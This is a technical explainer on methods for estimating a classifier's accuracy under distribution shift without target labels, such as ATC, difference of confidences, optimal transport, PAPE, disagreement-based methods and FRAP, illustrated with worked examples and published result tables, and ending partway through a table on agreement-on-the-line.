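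Temperature scaling is the usual way to correct confidence scores that don't match accuracy. A network produces a raw number for each category and then converts these numbers to probabilities. Temperature scaling divides the raw numbers by a single constant, the temperature, before the conversion. A temperature above 1 makes the probabilities less extreme without changing which category has the highest one. Developers choose the temperature that best fits the probabilities to the labels in the source data.

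Garg and colleagues found that temperature scaling cut the mean absolute error (MAE) of average confidence from 18.13 to 6.02 on natural shifts of ImageNet, which are new photographs and sketches of the same 1,000 categories. MAE here is the average gap in percentage points between estimated and true accuracy. Some error remains because a temperature fitted on the source doesn't guarantee calibration on the target.

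Average confidence can still be a reasonable choice in simple settings. Kivimäki, Nurminen and colleagues (2025), in *Confidence-based Estimators for Predictive Performance in Model Monitoring*, derived valid confidence intervals for it and compared it with more complex estimators under covariate shift. Average confidence beat them in many cases, but the best estimator depended heavily on the case. Their experiments used synthetic data and binary classifiers.

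### Difference of confidences

The source data show how far the model's confidence is from its accuracy, and difference of confidences uses that information. Devin Guillory and colleagues introduced it in 2021. In its plain form,

target accuracy = source accuracy − (source confidence − target confidence)

where each confidence is a mean over the domain. For the quiz, this gives 70% − (77.3% − 70%) = 62.7%. If average confidence falls by seven points, the method predicts that accuracy falls by seven points too. It doesn't need a calibrated model, only one whose overconfidence is the same size in both domains. Anyone looking up the formula should check the sign: Garg and colleagues print it as a formula for error but leave the confidence terms as they would be for accuracy, so that falling confidence would predict fewer errors.

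After temperature scaling, the model's mean confidence on the source is usually close to its accuracy there, so difference of confidences has little to correct and gives nearly the same estimate as average confidence. On the natural ImageNet shifts, scaling reduced the MAE from 18.13 to 6.02 for average confidence and from 8.13 to 5.76 for difference of confidences.

Overconfidence often grows as inputs become less familiar, so accuracy may fall two or three points for each point that confidence falls. Guillory and colleagues therefore also fitted a line that converts the change in confidence into a change in accuracy. This requires labeled data from several shifted domains, and the line may not carry over to a different kind of shift. Garg and colleagues fitted such a line on familiar kinds of animals and objects, using both altered and newly collected images, and then applied it to kinds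 that the model had never seen. Across four image collections, the line reduced the average error in estimated accuracy from 22–30 points to 9–18 points, which is still far too large for setting a cutoff.

Methods that measure the distance between source and target data face the same difficulty. As Białek and colleagues point out, a distance isn't in units of accuracy, so these methods have to learn how to convert it, often from many artificially shifted datasets. Large changes in the inputs may also have little effect on model performance.

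### Average thresholded confidence

Average thresholded confidence, or ATC, uses scores only to sort answers into two groups, so a score of 0.8 need not mean an 80% chance of being right. It picks a score level on the source data such that the share of answers below it equals the share of wrong answers. Its predicted error rate on the target is the share of target answers below the same level.

In the quiz, 30% of the source answers were wrong. The three lowest scores were 0.66, 0.58 and 0.41, and the next was 0.73, so any level between 0.66 and 0.73 will do, such as 0.70. Five of the ten target scores fall below 0.70, so ATC predicts 50% accuracy. The same twenty scores have now produced three different predictions:

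| Estimator | Predicted target accuracy |
|---|---|
| Average confidence | 70.0% |
| Difference of confidences | 62.7% |
| ATC | 50.0% |

ATC can estimate accuracy correctly without identifying which answers are wrong. On the source quiz, it counts the correct answer with a score of 0.58 as wrong and the incorrect answer with a score of 0.88 as right. The estimate is still correct because there is one mistake of each kind. Garg and colleagues explain that fitting the level balances the two kinds of mistake on the source, and that ATC predicts target accuracy correctly if they still balance on the target.

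For the same reason, the ATC threshold isn't a cutoff for deciding which questions to answer. If the model answered only the seven quiz questions scored at 0.70 or above, one answer would be wrong, even though ATC counts all seven as right.

### Which score to threshold

Garg and colleagues tried two confidence scores, the probability of the top category and the negative entropy of all the probabilities. Entropy is the sum of −p × ln(p) over the categories. It is zero when the model puts all its probability on one category and highest when it spreads its probability evenly, so low entropy means high confidence.

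The two scores can rank the same answers differently. Suppose a network sorts photographs into three categories, and its probabilities always follow one of three patterns. The network misclassifies 30 of the 100 photographs in the source data.

| Pattern | Probabilities | Entropy | Top probability at temperature 2 | Source photos | Wrong | Target photos |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sharp | 0.99, 0.005, 0.005 | 0.06 | 0.88 | 40 | 6 | 30 |
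| Spread | 0.80, 0.10, 0.10 | 0.64 | 0.59 | 30 | 12 | 40 |
| Split | 0.78, 0.21, 0.01 | 0.57 | 0.61 | 30 | 12 | 30 |

ATC sets its level so that 30 source photos fall on the low-confidence side. By top probability, the 30 split source photos score lowest, so the level falls between 0.78 and 0.80. Thirty of the 100 target photos are split, so the predicted accuracy is 70%. By entropy, the spread photos have the lowest confidence, because the network gives some probability to both of the other categories. Forty target photos are spread, so the predicted accuracy drops to 60%.

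The best-fitting temperature for these source photos is about 2, and it brings the top probabilities close to the true accuracies of 85%, 60% and 60%. It also swaps the order of the last two patterns, so the spread photos now have the lowest top probability, and ATC with top probability predicts 60% as well. If each pattern kept its source accuracy, the true target accuracy would be 67.5%, so ATC would be off by 2.5 points with one score and 7.5 with the other. Real networks produce far more than three patterns, so this example exaggerates the gap, but it shows that ATC can depend on a choice that source data alone can't settle.

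With only two categories, entropy and temperature scaling both preserve the order of the answers by top probability, so every version of ATC gives the same estimate.

### How accurate the estimates were

Garg and colleagues ran the main comparison of these methods in 2022. They trained a DenseNet-121 network on most of the image datasets, a small plain network on handwritten digits, and DistilBERT, a compact language model, on two text datasets. The figures below are MAEs after temperature scaling, averaged over four training runs.

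| Data and type of shift | Average confidence | Difference of confidences | ATC, top probability | ATC, entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, new photographs and sketches | 6.02 | 5.76 | 2.17 | 0.80 |
| ImageNet, blur, noise and other corruptions | 8.51 | 7.90 | 2.53 | 4.89 |
| CIFAR-10, new photographs | 6.89 | 6.07 | 3.02 | 2.85 |
| CIFAR-10, corruptions | 11.91 | 11.08 | 4.25 | 3.87 |
| CIFAR-100, corruptions | 13.10 | 10.14 | 4.75 | 4.94 |
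| Handwritten digits, other digit collections | 14.81 | 14.56 | 2.40 | 3.50 |
| Satellite images, later years and single regions | 12.84 | 4.45 | 2.70 | 2.72 |
| Cell images, new laboratory batches | 4.84 | 5.98 | 4.56 | 4.47 |
| Amazon reviews, new reviewers | 2.38 | 2.28 | 1.62 | 1.59 |
| Online comments, by identity group mentioned | 11.03 | 10.99 | 7.14 | 7.14 |

ATC was the most accurate of the four methods in every row, often by a factor of two or more. Results were similar with a second image network, ResNet-50. ATC did much worse on kinds of animals and objects missing from the training data, but it still beat the other methods.

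The best MAE, 0.80, is an average over only four target datasets, three of which are attempts to recreate ImageNet with the same collection process. Each corruption row averages over 95 datasets. An MAE also doesn't show how much the error varies between domains. A method that is off by four points on average will be off by more on some domains, and even four points is close to the limit for a user who allows 5% error.

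Temperature scaling improved ATC in most cases. It never made the estimate worse when the score was top probability, but with entropy it did in six of the 20 comparisons. Five of those changes were under half a point. The sixth was on ImageNet corruptions, where the MAE rose from 2.61 to 4.89, and ResNet-50 showed a similar jump, from 2.12 to 5.06. So the version of ATC that did best on new ImageNet photographs was the worse of the two on corrupted ones. Someone without target labels can't directly check which score suits their shift.

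### Why ATC can work, and when it is biased

ATC's results on images are empirical, but Garg and colleagues also proved that it estimates accuracy correctly in a simple model of shift. In that model, each input has a reliable feature, which always determines the label, and a spurious one, which usually agrees with the label in the source data but needn't do so elsewhere.

Imagine telling cows from camels. The reliable feature is the animal's shape, which lies evenly between 1 and 5 for cows and between −1 and −5 for camels. The spurious feature is the background, +1 for grass and −1 for sand. In the source data, 80% of the animals stand on their usual background. A trained classifier often relies on both features, so suppose this one computes

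total = shape + 2 × background

and answers "cow" if the total is positive and "camel" if it is negative. The further the total is from zero, the more confident the classifier is.

On the usual background, the two features support the same label. A cow on grass has a total between 3 and 7, so the classifier is always right and always confident. A cow on sand has a total of shape − 2, which is uniformly distributed between −1 and 3. The classifier misclassifies a quarter of these cows, those with a shape below 2. Camels have the same error rates with the backgrounds swapped. Since 20% of source animals are on the unusual background, the source error rate is 20% × 25% = 5%.

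ATC now sets its threshold at the distance from zero that 5% of the source images fall within. Only animals on the unusual background have totals within 3 of zero, and a quarter of those animals have totals between −0.5 and 0.5. The threshold is therefore 0.5, or a top probability of about 62%. For cows on sand, ATC wrongly counts totals between 0 and 0.5 as errors and misses the real errors between −1 and −0.5. These two groups are the same size, so the two mistakes cancel.

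If 60% of the target animals stand on the unusual background, the true error rate is 60% × 25% = 15%. The share of images below the level is also 60% × 25%, so ATC predicts an error rate of 15%. This holds for any mix of backgrounds, because all the errors and all the low scores come from the same group, so changing that group's size changes both by the same proportion. Garg and colleagues prove this for any classifier of this form that puts positive weight on the reliable feature.

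ATC's estimate doesn't depend on how confident the classifier is overall. If we multiply both weights by four, the classifier's answers stay the same but its probabilities become far more extreme. Average confidence then predicts about 95% accuracy on the target and difference of confidences about 92%, while ATC still predicts the correct 85%.

With finite data the estimate is close rather than exact. For a classifier that leans on the spurious feature in the usual direction, the gap is at most

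√(ln(8/δ) ÷ (n × m))

with probability at least 1 − δ, where n is the number of labeled source examples and m is the share of them with the unusual background. With 10,000 examples, a share of 20% and δ = 10%, that comes to 4.7 points. The rarer the group that produces the errors, the less the source data can reveal about it.

The proof requires the reliable feature to keep the same distribution on each background. Garg and colleagues show that ATC can overestimate accuracy if the feature's range shrinks in the target, as it would if all the animals were harder to recognize by shape. In the example, ATC stays exact under a mild shrinkage. If shapes run from 1 to 3 instead of 1 to 5, the lost images are ones that the classifier got right and ATC counted as right, and the rest keep their proportions.

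But if shapes run only from 1 to 2.2, the totals for cows on sand lie between −1 and 0.2. The classifier gets 83% of these cows wrong, but only 58% are within 0.5 of zero, where ATC counts them as errors. Most of the correctly classified images that ATC counted as errors are gone, while all the errors it misses remain. With 60% of the animals on the unusual background, ATC predicts 65% accuracy and the true accuracy is 50%.

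This failure happens under covariate shift, since a given shape still means the same animal and every target input could also have occurred in the source. ATC therefore assumes that the two kinds of mistake stay balanced, which covariate shift alone doesn't guarantee.

### Using the mix of predicted labels

A model that is failing on a new domain often gives the same answer for too many inputs. For example, a network might label most foggy photographs "ship", with high confidence each time. The methods described so far would miss this pattern because they use each answer's score separately.

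Lu, Qin and colleagues (2023), in *Characterizing Out-of-Distribution Error via Optimal Transport*, used optimal transport to correct average confidence. Their method, confidence optimal transport, assumes that the correct labels occur in the same proportions in the source and target domains. It assigns labels to the target inputs in those proportions, choosing the assignment that minimizes the average of one minus the model's probability for each input's assigned label. This minimum average is the predicted error rate.

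Suppose that half the source photographs show cats and half show dogs. On four target photographs, the model gives "dog" a probability of 0.9, 0.9, 0.8 and 0.6. Average confidence keeps all four "dog" labels, so the predicted error is (0.1 + 0.1 + 0.2 + 0.4) ÷ 4 = 20%. Confidence optimal transport must label two of them "cat" to match the source. Choosing the last two, which add 0.8 and 0.6, gives the lowest total, so the predicted error is (0.1 + 0.1 + 0.8 + 0.6) ÷ 4 = 40%. If two of the animals are cats, the true error is 50%.

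Average confidence uses the model's own predicted labels, which makes it the most optimistic estimate of this kind. Confidence optimal transport therefore never predicts a lower error. When the new domain's class proportions match the assumed ones, its predicted error is also at least half the mismatch between the predicted and true label proportions, however badly calibrated the model is. If the estimate used to set a cutoff is too pessimistic, the model abstains more than it needs to, which is usually the safer mistake.

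Lu and colleagues also tested a version that borrows from ATC. It sets a threshold on the costs so that the share of source examples above it equals the source error, then estimates the target error as the share of target examples above it. They used ResNets for images and DistilBERT for text. The table gives MAEs after temperature scaling, with ATC using entropy.

| Data and type of shift | Average confidence | ATC | Optimal transport | Optimal transport with a level |
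|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, corruptions | 9.10 | 3.37 | 2.17 | 1.70 |
| CIFAR-100, corruptions | 10.83 | 6.63 | 2.09 | 2.59 |
| ImageNet, corruptions | 10.34 | 3.41 | 3.24 | 1.42 |
| ImageNet, natural shifts | 8.50 | 2.60 | 3.88 | 2.41 |
| Tumor slides, other hospitals | 9.44 | 7.73 | 7.27 | 5.71 |
| Amazon reviews | 2.62 | 1.54 | 2.43 | 2.01 |
| Online comments | 1.54 | 2.30 | 1.23 | 4.68 |

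The new methods did best on corruptions, where the mix of labels stays fixed by design. On the online comments, where the mix changes, the version with a level was the worst of the four. This kind of change, called label shift, makes both versions less reliable. In the earlier example, once the shop has sold its faulty kettles, an assistant that answers "yes" far more often may well be right, but confidence optimal transport would treat the extra "yes" answers as likely errors.

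These comparisons also depend heavily on the setup. Lu and colleagues report an MAE of 2.60 for ATC with a ResNet-50 on natural ImageNet shifts, while Garg and colleagues report 0.73 with the same architecture. On the online comments, average confidence beat ATC in one paper and did clearly worse in the other.

Deng, Tu and colleagues (2025), in *Confidence and Dispersity as Signals*, compared 12 measures that use confidence, dispersity or both. Dispersity is how evenly a model's predictions spread across the categories. The best measure overall was the nuclear norm, which treats the predictions as a table of probabilities with one row per input and adds up the table's singular values. (These measure how much the table varies in each of its independent directions.) Scaled to a maximum of 1, it behaves like this for a large balanced set with two categories:

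| Predictions | Nuclear norm |
|---|---|
| Certain each time, half in each category | 1.00 |
| Certain each time, all in one category | 0.71 |
| 50% for each category every time | 0.50 |

Average confidence would score the first two cases equally, at 100%.

Deng and colleagues fitted a straight line between each measure and a model's accuracy across many test sets, and reported the fit as R², which is 1 when perfect. Averaged over their image benchmarks, the nuclear norm scored 0.984, confidence optimal transport 0.971, ATC 0.891 and average confidence 0.863. Some scores differed greatly between networks. For ConvNeXt on corrupted ImageNet photographs, ATC scored 0.409 and the nuclear norm 0.967. On a benchmark with more realistic corruptions, such as fog that thickens with distance, ATC scored slightly higher than the nuclear norm, at 0.985 against 0.975.

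A measure with a high R² tracks accuracy, but converting its value into an accuracy estimate requires a line fitted on test sets with known accuracy. A nuclear norm of 0.71, for example, doesn't by itself mean 71% accuracy. For photographs, a developer can make these test sets by blurring or darkening labeled source images. Deng and colleagues found that real shifted datasets fell close to a line fitted on such corruptions. It is less obvious how to produce a comparable range of labeled shifts for domains such as legal questions.

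Like confidence optimal transport, measures that use dispersity work best when the correct labels are spread evenly across the categories. Deng and colleagues made some categories rarer than others and found that measures combining confidence with dispersity became less reliable once the rarest category had less than 40% as many images as the most common one. Average confidence and difference of confidences stayed reliable at every level of imbalance tested, so they are safer when the mix of labels may have changed, even though they are less accurate on balanced data.

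### Recalibrating for the new inputs

Białek and colleagues call their estimator for yes-or-no models under covariate shift Probabilistic Adaptive Performance Estimation (PAPE). It combines calibration with the importance weights described in the previous section, in three steps:

1. Train a second classifier to tell source inputs from target inputs. If it gives a source input a probability h of coming from the target, that input's weight is h ÷ (1 − h), multiplied by the number of source inputs over the number of target inputs.
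2. Using the weighted source data, learn how often the answer is "yes" at each score.
3. Apply this corrected scale to the target scores, and average the resulting chances that the model's answers are right.

Suppose a model predicts whether people earn more than a certain amount, and 100 people in the source data get a score of 0.8. Eighty of them have a degree, and 72 of those earn more than the amount. Of the 20 without a degree, 8 do. In total 80 of the 100 do, so the score is calibrated. In the target domain, only 20% of the people with this score have a degree. The weights are 20 ÷ 80 = 0.25 for people with degrees and 80 ÷ 20 = 4 for the others, so the corrected share is

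(72 × 0.25 + 8 × 4) ÷ (80 × 0.25 + 20 × 4) = 50%

A score of 0.8 now counts as a 50% chance of being right. Average confidence would have kept the 80%.

Białek and colleagues prove that the error in the accuracy estimate is at most the calibration error, averaged over the scores, that remains on the target domain after the correction. The method also estimates accuracy at every score level, which is closer to what setting a cutoff requires than a single accuracy estimate for the whole domain.

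They tested it on US census records from all 50 states. They trained five types of model on 2015 data, gave the estimators labeled data from 2016, and tested on batches of 2,000 records from 2017 and 2018. After filtering, 959 combinations of dataset and model and more than 36,000 batches remained. They measured the gap between estimated and actual accuracy in standard errors, the amount by which a batch's accuracy typically varies by chance. For a model that is 80% accurate, one standard error is about 0.9 percentage points.

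| Estimator | Average miss, in standard errors |
|---|---|
| PAPE | 0.97 |
| Importance weighting | 1.04 |
| Calibration on the source, without weights | 1.08 |
| Difference of confidences | 1.13 |
| ATC | 1.58 |
| Assuming that accuracy hasn't changed | 1.62 |
| Confidence optimal transport | 2.10 |

Chance alone would produce an average miss of about 0.8, so PAPE has little room left to improve. But its lead over plain importance weighting is small, and three of the four authors worked at NannyML, a company that makes software for monitoring models. The methods that did well on images ranked surprisingly low. ATC was hardly better than assuming no change, and confidence optimal transport was worse. The tests here mostly involved mild shifts from one year to the next, with two possible answers, often in unequal proportions. That is very different from sorting blurred photographs into a thousand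 categories.

PAPE fails under concept shift, and it can't correct for target inputs that have no counterpart in the source data, because their weights are undefined. The second classifier needs more data as the number of features grows, so Białek and colleagues expect the method to work best on data with few features, unlike text and images.

A real change of domain may also violate the assumption in more than one way at once. *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift* considers deployed systems in which the population changes while data quality also declines. Suppose the income model's new records come from younger people and a faulty form also leaves some fields blank. The same recorded input would then no longer imply the same chance of a high income, and PAPE's weights would correct only for the change in age.

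## How does disagreement between models predict accuracy?

The estimators in the previous section all need a confidence score from the model, but another family of methods needs only answers. If two models answer the same question differently, at least one of them is wrong, so how often they disagree is some evidence of how often they err. This evidence is weak on its own, because two models that are each wrong on 20% of inputs could disagree on anywhere from 0% of inputs, if they make identical mistakes, to 40%, if they never err on the same input.

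In 2020 Preetum Nakkiran and Yamini Bansal trained two networks of the same design on separate samples of data and found that the two disagreed about as often as each one erred. Jiang, Nagarajan and colleagues (2021), in *Assessing Generalization via Disagreement*, found that the disagreement rate nearly equals the error rate even when both networks learn from the same examples and differ only in their random starting weights or the order of the examples. They call this the generalization disagreement equality. To use it, a developer trains the network twice, runs both copies on the unlabeled inputs, and takes the share of differing answers as an estimate of the error rate.

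The table gives averages over 100 networks that they trained on 10,000 images from CIFAR-10.

| What differs between the two training runs | Error | Disagreement |
|---|---|---|
| Images and starting weights | 33.6% | 34.8% |
| Images only | 34.1% | 35.4% |
| Starting weights only | 33.7% | 30.7% |
| Order of the images only | 33.5% | 30.2% |

When copies of a network were trained on the same images, their disagreement rate was about three percentage points lower than their error rate. In some of the other networks tested, the error rate was up to 1.3 times the disagreement rate. Training every copy on the same images requires no extra training data, but the resulting estimates of accuracy therefore tend to be too high.

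### Why the two rates can match

Jiang and colleagues explain the match through the calibration of a group of copies rather than of a single model. Suppose a developer trains a very large number of copies of a spam filter and records, for each email, the share of copies that answer "spam". The group has class-wise calibration if 80% of the emails that 80% of the copies label "spam" are spam, and the same holds for every other share and for the "not spam" label.

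When 80% of the copies in a calibrated group answer "spam" on each of 100 emails, 80 of the emails are spam and 20 are legitimate. Two copies picked at random disagree on an email with probability 0.8 × 0.2 + 0.2 × 0.8 = 32%. A single copy is wrong on 20% of the 80 spam emails and 80% of the 20 legitimate ones. That makes 16 + 16 = 32 errors, so its error rate is also 32%. In general, when a fraction q of the copies in a calibrated group answer "spam", both rates are 2q(1 − q).

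Since the rates match at every level, they match over all the emails:

| Copies answering "spam" | Emails | Spam among them | Disagreement | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 400 | 400 | 0% | 0% |
| 80% | 300 | 240 | 32% | 32% |
| 50% | 100 | 50 | 50% | 50% |
| 0% | 200 | 0 | 0% | 0% |
| All | 1,000 | 690 | 14.6% | 14.6% |

The disagreement rate matches the error rate over groups of emails, but not on single emails. If each copy has an 80% chance of labeling an email spam, two copies disagree on it 32% of the time, but one copy errs 20% of the time if the email is spam and 80% of the time if it isn't. Real networks also disagree more often than they err on some inputs and less often on others.

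The equality also applies to the average error rate of the copies. If the developer deployed the majority answer of all the copies, the error rate in this example would be 11%, and the disagreement rate would be higher than that.

The proof covers the average over all possible pairs of copies, but a developer would normally train just one pair. In the CIFAR-10 experiments, one pair was enough because the disagreement rate varied by only about two percentage points between pairs. Jiang and colleagues call this surprising, since a group of two copies is very badly calibrated, and they only partly explain it.

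### Where the guarantee stops

Suppose the developer sells the filter to a company whose mail is different. The copies give the same answers in the same proportions, but at the 80% level only 60% of the emails are spam, and 10% of the emails that every copy calls spam are legitimate. Error at the 80% level is 0.6 × 20% + 0.4 × 80% = 44%, and the unanimous "spam" answers now produce 40 errors instead of none. Disagreement is still 14.6%, but the true error rate is 22.2%.

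Jiang and colleagues prove that the gap between error and disagreement can't exceed the group's calibration error. For the labels that received a given share of copies, calibration implies how many should be right. The calibration error is the sum, over all shares, of the differences between that number and the actual number. In the new company's mail, the differences add up to 200 per 1,000 emails, so the bound allows a gap of 20 points, while the actual gap is 7.6. The bound was loose on CIFAR-10 too, with calibration errors of 4 to 10 points and gaps of 1 to 3.

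Kirsch and Gal (2022), in *A Note on "Assessing Generalization of SGD via Disagreement"*, object that the argument is circular. Knowing that the bound is small on a new domain requires measuring calibration there, which takes labels, and anyone with those labels can measure the error directly. The alternative is to assume that calibration carries over from the source domain. They tested this by running 25 networks trained on CIFAR-10 on CIFAR-10 test images and on CINIC-10, which adds shrunken ImageNet pictures of the same ten categories. Calibration got worse as they included images with more disagreement, even on CIFAR-10, and it was markedly worse on CINIC-10. They saw the same with ImageNet and with PACS, a collection of photographs, paintings, cartoons and sketches of the same seven categories.

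Jiang and colleagues concede in the final version of their paper that having to check calibration with labels would defeat the purpose of the method.

The experiments weaken the guarantee more than the estimate, though. In the same tests, error grew almost linearly with disagreement, and the gap between the two leveled off as disagreement rose. Calibration doesn't explain this pattern. Later work on agreement-on-the-line, by some of the same researchers as the original paper, relies on a linear relation between models instead of assuming that error equals disagreement. With only one pair of copies, the size of the gap is still unknown, even if the gap is steady.

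Disagreement has a poor record of predicting accuracy on shifted data. Jiang and colleagues trained pairs of networks on one of the four PACS styles and tested them on the others. For networks pretrained on ImageNet, the equality between disagreement and test error held approximately, except from photographs to cartoons or sketches and from sketches to photographs. Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Bridging Domain Expertise and Generalization for Performance Estimation*, compared nine existing estimators on 18 image test settings. Disagreement between two runs had the largest average error, at 14.87 points. It was more accurate than ATC on all four settings built from CIFAR, but its error exceeded 30 points on a 200-category version of ImageNet.

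### When two models share a mistake

Disagreement can't reveal a mistake that both models make in the same way. For questions with two possible answers, Chen, Liu and colleagues (2021), in *Detecting Errors and Estimating Accuracy on Unlabeled Data with Self-training Ensembles*, derive a formula equivalent to

disagreement = first model's error + second model's error − 2 × (share of inputs that both get wrong)

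Suppose the first model gets 200 of 1,000 inputs wrong, so that its true error rate is 20%.

| Second model's wrong answers | Shared with the first model | Disagreement |
|---|---|---|
| 200 | 0 | 40% |
| 200 | 40 | 32% |
| 200 | 100 | 20% |
| 200 | 150 | 10% |
| 200 | 200 | 0% |
| 100 | 100 | 10% |
| 0 | 0 | 20% |

Suppose two models each get 200 of 1,000 questions wrong. Their disagreement rate equals their 20% error rate if they share exactly half of their mistakes. Disagreement then misses the 100 mistakes they share but counts 100 that only the second model makes, and these cancel out. That is much more overlap than chance would produce. If the models erred independently, they would share about 40 mistakes, and disagreement would overstate the error rate. If they shared three quarters of their mistakes, the estimate would drop to 10%, and someone with an error limit of 15% would let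 the first model answer everything, even though its true error rate is 20%.

A more accurate second model doesn't necessarily help. If it gets only 100 inputs wrong, and the first model also gets all of those wrong, disagreement is again 10%.

With more than two possible answers, two models can both be wrong and still disagree, so disagreement misses only the inputs where they give the same wrong answer. For example, if exactly one model is wrong on 200 of 1,000 inputs and both give the same wrong answer on another 100, they disagree on 20% of inputs. Disagreement rises to 25% if their wrong answers differ on 50 of those 100.

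The formula doesn't include calibration, and Chen and colleagues point out that the disagreement rate can match the error rate without it. In their example, two models each get two of four inputs wrong, and they share one mistake. They disagree on two inputs, so the disagreement rate is 50%, which is also the first model's error rate. This holds however confident the second model is in its answers.

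Shared mistakes matter most among the answers that a cutoff would accept. In the new company's mail, 10% of the emails that every copy calls spam are not spam. These emails look like the safest ones to accept because their disagreement rate is zero.

### Training models to disagree

Chen and colleagues try to make shared mistakes rarer by training the second opinion on the target inputs themselves. Their method, self-training ensembles, checks one finished model against a group of others:

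1. Train five models on the labeled source data.
2. Run them on the target inputs, and flag every input where their majority answer differs from the finished model's answer.
3. Train the five further on the source data plus the flagged inputs, using the majority answers as labels and giving the flagged inputs a tenth of the weight.
4. Flag again with the updated models, and continue for five rounds in total. The share of inputs left unflagged is the estimated accuracy.

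The labels in step 3 can be wrong as long as they differ from the finished model's answer, because the aim is to make the group disagree with that model wherever it is wrong. Some of the labels will be right, and training on those teaches the group about the new domain. When the group can't get an input right, varied answers still help, because a majority is then unlikely to choose the finished model's wrong answer.

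Chen and colleagues tested two ways of building the group. One starts each model from different random weights. The other, which they call representation matching, trains a network to process source and target inputs as similarly as possible and saves a copy after each pass through the data. They compared both with average confidence and with proxy risk, an earlier method that trains a second model to disagree with the first as much as possible. The table shows the average error of each method's accuracy estimates, in percentage points, over 59 pairs of source and target data.

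| Data | Average confidence | Proxy risk | Group, random starts | Group, matching |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten and printed digits | 40.4 | 8.5 | 16.4 | 2.3 |
| Office objects from three image sources | 5.4 | 3.3 | 5.1 | 2.9 |
| CIFAR-10, severe corruptions | 35.3 | 5.3 | 14.9 | 2.2 |
| Wild animals, new camera locations | 38.8 | 11.9 | 1.5 | 3.5 |
| Amazon reviews, other product types | 29.0 | 2.1 | 6.5 | 1.8 |

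An error of two or three points on shifted data is very good, though the comparison predates ATC. The choice of group matters a great deal. Matching was far better on digits and corrupted photographs, but random starts were better on the animal pictures, where some species are much more common than others and the mix differs between source and target. Matching can fail in that situation because it may line up the wrong categories. Chen and colleagues say picking the best version takes some prior knowledge of the data.

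Self-training ensembles also flag individual answers, so they are closer to an abstention rule than methods that only estimate overall accuracy. Chen and colleagues score the flags with F1, which is 1 when the flagged answers are exactly the wrong ones. Matching scored 0.88 on digits, 0.87 on corrupted photographs, 0.80 on animals and 0.77 on office objects, but only 0.43 on Amazon reviews, even though its estimate of overall accuracy was closest on the reviews. When a method flags about as many answers as are wrong, an F1 of 0.43 means that more than half of the flagged answers were right and more than half of the errors went unflagged.

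Chen and colleagues also prove that the method works if the group is nearly always right where the finished model is right, keeps disagreeing on flagged inputs, and is either right or varied on the remaining errors. Only the second condition can be checked without target labels. Using target labels, they found all three roughly satisfied on one pair of digit collections. Kirsch and Gal's objection therefore applies here too, although the conditions are about the group and a developer can influence them through training.

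### Borrowing an outside model

Fused Reference Alignment Prediction (FRAP), a method by Li and colleagues, gets its second set of predictions from a pretrained model, either CLIP or SigLIP. Both were trained on huge numbers of captioned images and can classify a photograph by measuring how well it matches the name of each category.

CLIP's raw match scores barely differ between categories, so its probabilities come out almost equal even when its top choice is right. FRAP corrects this with temperature scaling, choosing the temperature that brings CLIP's probabilities as close as possible to the tested model's on the unlabeled target images. It then averages the two sets of probabilities, giving more weight to whichever model is more confident about the image. This average, called the reference, stands in for the missing label. To score each image, FRAP multiplies the tested model's probability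 for each category by the reference's and adds up the products. Finally, it applies ATC to these scores.

Suppose the tested model gives a photograph a 90% chance of being a dog and a 10% chance of being a cat, and CLIP, after scaling, gives 30% and 70%. The weights are 0.9 ÷ 1.6 = 0.56 for the tested model and 0.7 ÷ 1.6 = 0.44 for CLIP, so the reference probability of "dog" is about 64%. The score is 0.9 × 0.64 + 0.1 × 0.36 = 0.61. If CLIP had given "dog" 70%, the score would have been 0.75. With a level of 0.7, FRAP would count the prediction as an error in the first case and as correct in the second, although the tested model was equally confident in both.

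Li and colleagues report the lowest average error of any method they tested, using CLIP, but splitting their 18 settings gives a less flattering picture:

| Method | 4 CIFAR settings | 14 other settings | All 18 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disagreement between two runs | 11.08 | 15.95 | 14.87 |
| ATC, top probability | 14.56 | 6.70 | 8.45 |
| Optimal transport with a level | 11.98 | 5.22 | 6.72 |
| FRAP with SigLIP | 10.83 | 6.32 | 7.32 |
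| FRAP with CLIP | 5.20 | 6.91 | 6.53 |

FRAP with CLIP was the best method on six of the 18 settings. Its narrow overall lead over optimal transport came entirely from CIFAR, and on the other settings it did worse than both optimal transport and ATC.

Much of FRAP's accuracy doesn't come from the outside model. When the researchers replaced CLIP with random probabilities, the average error was 8.10, slightly better than ATC, so CLIP's knowledge accounts for only about a point and a half of the improvement. Treating CLIP's answers as the true labels gave an error of 10.32, because the tested model is then marked wrong on every image that it gets right and CLIP gets wrong. With SigLIP, a fixed temperature gave an error of 5.65, better than the 7.32 from the temperature FRAP chose, but a user without labels couldn't have known to prefer the fixed one. Li and colleagues leave open how to choose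 the outside model. They tested only image classification and suggest language as future work.

### What a second opinion costs

Using the disagreement equality requires one additional training run, after which checking a new domain only requires running both copies of the model on it. The extra run takes little compute for a small image classifier, but most users of a large commercial model can't train it at all.

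Self-training ensembles need more compute, and much of that computation recurs with every new domain. With five models and five rounds, each domain takes 25 passes over the source data, in addition to training the initial models. Chen and colleagues used 20 models for the Amazon reviews, which makes 100 passes. The developer must also still have the source data and be able to train on it.

FRAP requires no training beyond fitting a single temperature, which makes it the most practical of the three for someone who has only a finished classifier and access to its probabilities. It does need some labeled source images to set its level, and it has to run the outside model on every image.

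An outside model may have learned from the same material as the model it is checking. In the CIFAR-10 experiments, copies trained on separate images disagreed slightly more often than they erred, and copies trained on the same images disagreed less often. Two models from different companies could be closer to the second case if both learned from the same web pages, which is a particular concern with language models. Their owners rarely publish the full training data, so a user may have no way to find out how much of it two models share.

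## What is agreement-on-the-line, and how accurate are its predictions?

The rate at which two copies of a network disagree tends to be close to their error rate, but measuring the difference on a new domain requires labels. Agreement-on-the-line estimates this difference from a collection of models. It builds on an earlier finding about how the accuracy of many models changes between two domains.

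### Accuracy on a line

In *Accuracy on the Line*, Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021) trained more than 3,000 models and tested them on their source domains and on various target domains. For each pair of domains, they plotted each model as a dot, with source accuracy on the horizontal axis and target accuracy on the vertical axis. On many shifts the dots fell almost exactly on a straight line, so although the models did worse on the target, their source accuracy predicted how much worse. The older theory of domain shift only limits how far the two accuracies can differ, so it would have allowed the dots to fill a wide band.

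The line is much straighter if both axes use the probit of accuracy. The probit of 80% is the point on a standard bell curve with 80% of the area to its left, measured in standard deviations from the middle.

| Accuracy | 50% | 60% | 70% | 80% | 90% | 95% | 99% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
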